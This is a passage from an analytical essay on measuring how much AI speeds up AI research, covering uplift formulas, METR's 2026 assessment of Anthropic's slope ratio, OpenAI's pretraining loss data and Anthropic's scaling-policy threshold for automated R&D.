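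Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally. This gives some support to both numbers, but other assumptions would have fitted too. Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 12 makes capabilities progress almost three times as fast, which is more than METR found. Cotra explains the difference by diminishing returns. Alternatively, the staff may overestimate their gain, or chips may hold research back more than Greenblatt assumes. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no diminishing returns, an uplift of 12 makes capabilities progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches the AI Futures Project's estimate.

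If improvements are getting harder to find, the multiplier is higher than the measured acceleration. If chips are the constraint, further gains in uplift will barely speed up progress until the company gets more chips.

### If the experiments got more chips too

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its usual rate, which Tadepalli questions. A company whose researchers suddenly work much faster has a strong reason to give them more chips, because otherwise they can't test all their ideas. Tadepalli supposes that Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion to AI uplift.

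Under Greenblatt's rule, if labour and experiment compute rise by the same factor, research speeds up by that factor. To make software progress 2.5 times as fast, Anthropic's researchers would then need an uplift of 2.5 instead of 5.3. Tadepalli calculates that AI would account for less than half of the acceleration, compared with the 80% that METR tentatively estimated.

Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This doesn't settle Tadepalli's point, which is about the chips that researchers use for experiments. But Tadepalli's argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do. Figures for Anthropic's experiment compute over the past year would be much better evidence.

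The progress multiplier compares companies with nearly the same computing power, so it doesn't credit AI with the extra chips. Some people might still want to, since the company bought or reassigned them because AI made them more useful.

### How Greenblatt's estimates fared

In the spring, Greenblatt guessed that AI sped up all research labour by a factor of 1.55, and research engineering alone by about 1.75. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that by August he had privately given a figure of 1.7 for all labour. Under his rule, a 1.7 speedup makes software progress 1.34 times as fast and capabilities progress 1.23 times as fast. The capabilities figure is in the middle of the 1.15 to 1.3 range he expected for the year.

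The AI Futures Project reads METR's assessment as a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI. Measured as the increase above 1, that is more than twice as large as Greenblatt's highest figure. A different labour exponent can't explain the miss. For an uplift of 1.7 to make capabilities progress 1.7 times as fast, software progress would have to be 2.05 times as fast, which requires an exponent of about 1.35. Software progress would then have sped up more than the researchers themselves did, without any extra chips.

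So if METR is right about the pace and about AI's part in it, researcher uplift at Anthropic must have been well above 1.7 by autumn (Greenblatt's rule gives about 3.7). Anthropic's published estimate of the speed-up was closer to METR's than Greenblatt's was. Mowshowitz notes that the document Anthropic released with Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

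If Tadepalli is right, however, Greenblatt's estimate of uplift was closer to correct, and the mistake was leaving out the growth in experiment compute.

### Which numbers rest on data

| Number in the conversion | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Labour exponent | 0.55 (Greenblatt), 0.5 (Cotra) | Judgment; a simplifying assumption |
| Elasticity between labour and compute | 1 | Judgment |
| Software's share of normal progress | One half to two thirds | Mostly judgment |
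| Speed compared with headcount | 30 times faster gives 7, 30 times as many people gives a further 3 | Informal polls, adjusted by the forecasters |
| Growth of compute | Threefold a year | Observed growth |
| How quickly improvements get harder to find | Varies by study | Past growth of research inputs and software efficiency |

The parameter in the last row is the best supported of those in the formula itself. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates diminishing returns from past growth in research inputs and software efficiency. If both grow steadily, the equation above implies that λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. But nobody observes research effort directly, so forecasters have to construct it from labour and compute, and even this estimate depends on how they combine the two. The same paper's estimate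 of the initial speed-up from automating research relies largely on surveys of AI researchers and a simple formula like Greenblatt's.

Economists would usually estimate the exponents from what companies spend on each input. In a competitive market, under a formula like Greenblatt's, if a company spends twice as much on one input as on another, that input's exponent should be twice as large. AI companies spend more on compute than on researchers, which suggests that the labour exponent is below 0.5. But one commenter in a discussion of this method guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips. That guess differed from what the company's spending implies by a factor of about nine. Either the guess is far off or AI companies don't behave as the method assumes, perhaps because they can't simply hire more people as good as those they have. An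 attempt to estimate the elasticity from wages had the same problem and produced two very different answers.

Some models avoid the problem by making a stronger assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* counts only experiment compute as research effort, partly to simplify the equations, so researcher uplift has no effect on progress in its model. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, that assumption no longer holds at Anthropic, unless AI helped mainly by getting more out of the same chips.

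An AI company could estimate the labour exponent from its own records if it measured uplift, experiment compute and software progress separately over a year or two. So far, forecasters have had to use the exponent to infer uplift from the pace of progress, or the pace from uplift, so they could test the exponent only against the staff's own reports. The company's records might also show whether many improvements to algorithms work only in larger training runs, a possibility Davidson raises. If so, even very fast researchers would have to wait for the company's training compute to grow before they could find them.

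## Reading the speed-up from the models' own progress

If AI speeds up a company's research, the company's models should start to improve faster than they used to. An analyst can check this without asking researchers how productive they feel or guessing what their code is worth. She plots each model's capability against its date, fits a line and looks for a point where the line gets steeper. Working out how much of that change AI caused is much harder.

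### Putting models on one scale

No single benchmark lasts long enough for such a plot. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the scores stop rising. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore joins many benchmarks together, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has a capability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a steepness a. A model's expected score is

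score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known scores. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units more capable scores 88%. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they were never given the same test. The units are arbitrary. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150.

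The formula also shows why saturated benchmarks are nearly useless for measuring progress. A model's score rises from 50% to 73% when the model goes from zero to one unit above the benchmark's difficulty. Going from four units to five raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a few wrongly marked questions could hide.

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, called AECI. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable to public ECI scores.

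Once every model has a score, the analyst can fit a line with one bend in it:

score = c + p·t + q·max(0, t − T)

Here t is time and T is the date of the bend. The line rises by p points per year before T and by p + q points per year after it. The *slope ratio* is (p + q)/p. In November 2026, METR estimated a ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic, with the bend in October 2025. The later part of the line rises by about 29 points per year, so the earlier part must have risen by about 15 points per year.

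### A bigger model or faster research

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored well above the trend line for the company's earlier models. People disagreed about whether this was the start of faster progress. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models, in which case the jump might happen only once. Anthropic might also have tuned its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to Epoch AI's independent ones. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but gave no details.

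A single jump can look like a bend at first. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year, and half a year after the supposed bend a larger model puts the company six months ahead of its old trend. It has gained 15 points in half a year, a rate of 30 a year, so the slope ratio appears to be 2. If progress then continues at the old rate, the company will have gained 22.5 points one year after the supposed bend, and the ratio falls to 1.5. After two years it is 1.25, whereas it would still be 2 if progress had really doubled in speed.

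In spring 2026, there were hardly any models after the bend, so the choice of models could change the ratio a lot. Opus 4.7 came out soon after Mythos Preview but belonged to the smaller class. An analyst who counts only models that set a new record would ignore it if it scored below Mythos Preview, and her line would end at the jump. Another analyst might fit a line through the Opus models alone, to see whether that class had also begun to improve faster.

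Data from more models has since made a pure jump less likely. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A mixture of the two remains possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a separate slope afterwards. This version also fits the data well, and its later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. The post also notes that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably other versions of them. If so, the chart has fewer independent observations than dots.

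### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to measure a company's acceleration from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The work lasted from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

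METR also saw forecasts for a future model and metrics on both main stages of training. It worked from records and interviews, and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that one of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. Release dates can distort the slope. If a company used to release models one month after its staff got them and a year later waits four months, a year of progress inside the company appears to outsiders to have taken fifteen months.

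Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The benchmark evidence gives these results:

| Estimate from AECI | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
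| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because a capability index has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than the analyst assumed, the newest models are further apart too, and the line through them is steeper. Varying the assumption gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So AECI alone is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show by how much.

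METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.9 may be more accurate for Anthropic. METR also notes that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would raise the ratio even if its recent progress were ordinary.

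The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. A model that gets better at these doesn't necessarily get better at deciding which experiment to run. METR called the link between benchmark performance and broader abilities uncertain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

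METR based its conclusion on more evidence than AECI, but readers can't see most of it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make them harder to check.

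Even publishing all the evidence might not settle the question. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

METR disclosed two other facts that could affect how much readers trust its judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access.

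### How much of the bend came from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, an estimate based on judgement rather than calculation. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the causes either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

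The slope ratio exceeds 1 by 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that excess, or 0.72, then AI alone would have raised the old pace 1.72-fold. This matches the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project took from the assessment. With the same 80% share, a slope ratio of 1.3 would give 1.24, and a ratio of 3 would give 2.6. All of these figures are within METR's stated uncertainty, even before considering any doubt about the 80%.

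The attribution to AI would be easier to believe if AI could make research discoveries by itself, but on the evidence so far it mostly can't. METR reports that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tests whether AI agents can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. In the first version, the human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and the best agent achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

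This is compatible with a doubling of progress. A researcher who can use AI to test a good idea in an afternoon instead of three days gets a lot of help, even if the AI could never have had the idea. But the result counts against the view that AI's own discoveries explain the acceleration. It comes from a single technique, and 15% could mean either that the agents found a small part of a good solution or that they found a weaker solution that happened to help. Testing more techniques would show how typical the result is.

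### An earlier bend with another cause

Progress in AI capabilities had sped up once before, when AI could hardly have been the reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration with eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Any flexible curve can be made to fit past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test.

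Epoch AI did this for four measures: the ECI, METR's *time horizon* (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), a mathematics index, and a coding index called WeirdML V2. On all but WeirdML, two separate lines described progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

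A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setting developers haven't focused their training on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a bend reliably. But the three measures on which progress did speed up all concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

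The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist uses the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 to challenge METR's attribution. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year, argues that the 2024 bend came from OpenAI's models. Their slope roughly doubled, while the slope for Anthropic's models stayed the same until late 2025 and then doubled too. If AI assistance caused the doubling at Anthropic, it is odd that the change looks so much like the one at OpenAI a year earlier, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Perhaps Anthropic just got the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning later.

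This is a serious objection. OpenAI's steeper slope lasted, so the fact that Anthropic's has lasted a year doesn't show that AI caused it. The objection would also help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, since much of the industry had sped up before October 2025.

METR allows that other causes were important when the acceleration began, which is compatible with part of nostalgebraist's explanation. They disagree about what keeps the pace up now, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Outsiders therefore have to choose between nostalgebraist's explanation, which they can check against public scores, and the judgement of people at METR, who have seen more evidence.

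There were also other reasons to expect fast progress in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because companies would greatly increase their training compute. METR is confident that compute growth didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but this isn't evidence against that cause at other companies.

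Davidson points out that if AI didn't cause the speed-up, then progress sped up without much growth in researchers' effort. The same effort must therefore bring more progress than it used to, as happened with reinforcement learning. So someone who is sceptical about today's uplift should expect more progress from each future increase in research effort.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Like AECI, the capability index in OpenAI's November report scores finished models, so a rise can come from any part of their training. Later that month, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper gives a record of the *pretraining loss* of OpenAI's models, which measures progress in pretraining alone.

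Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts:

loss = −(average of ln P)

P is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. *Perplexity* is e to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Unlike a benchmark score, the loss doesn't reach a ceiling once a model can answer all the questions.

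Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with a single bend to OpenAI's loss data for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the bend and about 14% a year after it.

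The ratio of 7.1 is high mainly because the earlier slope was close to zero, so it doesn't mean that research at OpenAI goes seven times as fast. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's finished models improved greatly over that period, mostly through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

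So OpenAI's finished models began improving faster in 2024, while its pretraining loss began falling faster only in 2026. An analyst with only the loss data would have missed the first acceleration, and a benchmark index can't show that pretraining had stalled in the meantime.

The bend of 2026 also has an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw recalls that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If a company's methods improve steadily but it can't use them for two years, and it then puts everything into new models over the next six months, two and a half years of progress arrive in half a year. The loss then falls five times as fast as the methods improved. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but considers it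 the default explanation.

The measurement is also in doubt. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and it isn't clear that the published figures correct for this. OpenAI admits that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he warns that it ignores reinforcement learning. With two curves, readers can check whether pretraining sped up at both companies at once. A shared speed-up would still be hard to attribute to AI, because both companies may have used AI, bought more chips and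 learned similar tricks in the same period.

### From a slope ratio to the progress multiplier

A slope ratio compares a company's current rate of progress with its past rate, while the progress multiplier compares it with the rate the company would have today without AI. Converting the ratio into the multiplier therefore depends on that no-AI rate.

If two thirds of normal progress comes from software, and training compute still contributes at its old rate, METR's ratio of 1.9 means that software progress is 2.35 times as fast as it used to be. Dividing 2.35 by the pace software would have today without AI, relative to its old pace, gives the progress multiplier:

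| Assumption about today's company without AI | Pace of its software progress, relative to the past | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements have become harder to find | 0.8 (invented) | 2.94 |
| Nothing else has changed | 1 | 2.35 |
| Causes other than AI explain a fifth of the acceleration | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Causes other than AI explain all of it | 2.35 | 1 |

The last row takes nostalgebraist's explanation to its limit. The third row uses METR's 80%. In that row, overall progress without AI would be 1.18 times its old pace, because the other causes would still be at work. AI therefore makes overall progress 1.9/1.18, or 1.61, times as fast as it would be without AI. Adding AI's share to the old pace instead gives 1.72.

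The first row shows how a slope ratio can understate AI's help, because help that only prevents a slowdown doesn't make the trend steeper. The ratio is also slightly too low because AI already helped a little in the baseline period.

All four rows also assume that a point on AECI represents the same proportional gain in effective compute in 2026 as in 2024. No one has shown this, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from doubts about the same scale.

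### How Anthropic judged its own threshold

Anthropic has its own reason to measure the pace of progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. As Cotra summarises the version of July 2026, the company meets the threshold when both of these hold:

- it observes or expects capabilities progress to go twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research;
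- it can plausibly attribute this to AI automating research, and not to more compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's threshold differs slightly from what METR estimated. Anthropic has to use its fastest earlier period as the baseline, so a slow period before late 2025 shouldn't make the threshold easier to reach. But it's enough for the company to expect its pace to double, and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

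In April 2026, Anthropic judged that the speed-up from AI was well short of a doubling. Its staff reported only about a tenth of the uplift that Anthropic thought a doubling would require, and it attributed the gains in Mythos Preview that it could explain to human research.

Anthropic's second risk report, published on August 14, still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The models had saturated the company's best tests of research tasks. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

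METR read a private version of the report, whose central estimate, according to Brinsa, was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" fairly described the central estimate but gave readers no idea how close it was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

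METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on November 5, the same day as METR's larger assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning. If they had, the warning came at least three and a half months late, and Anthropic's staff were using the models to build the next ones during that time.

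Around the same time, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its filing to sell shares to the public. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thought the company had already met it.

In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy counts an expected doubling as much as an observed one, so the filing doesn't confirm METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was already moving in October.
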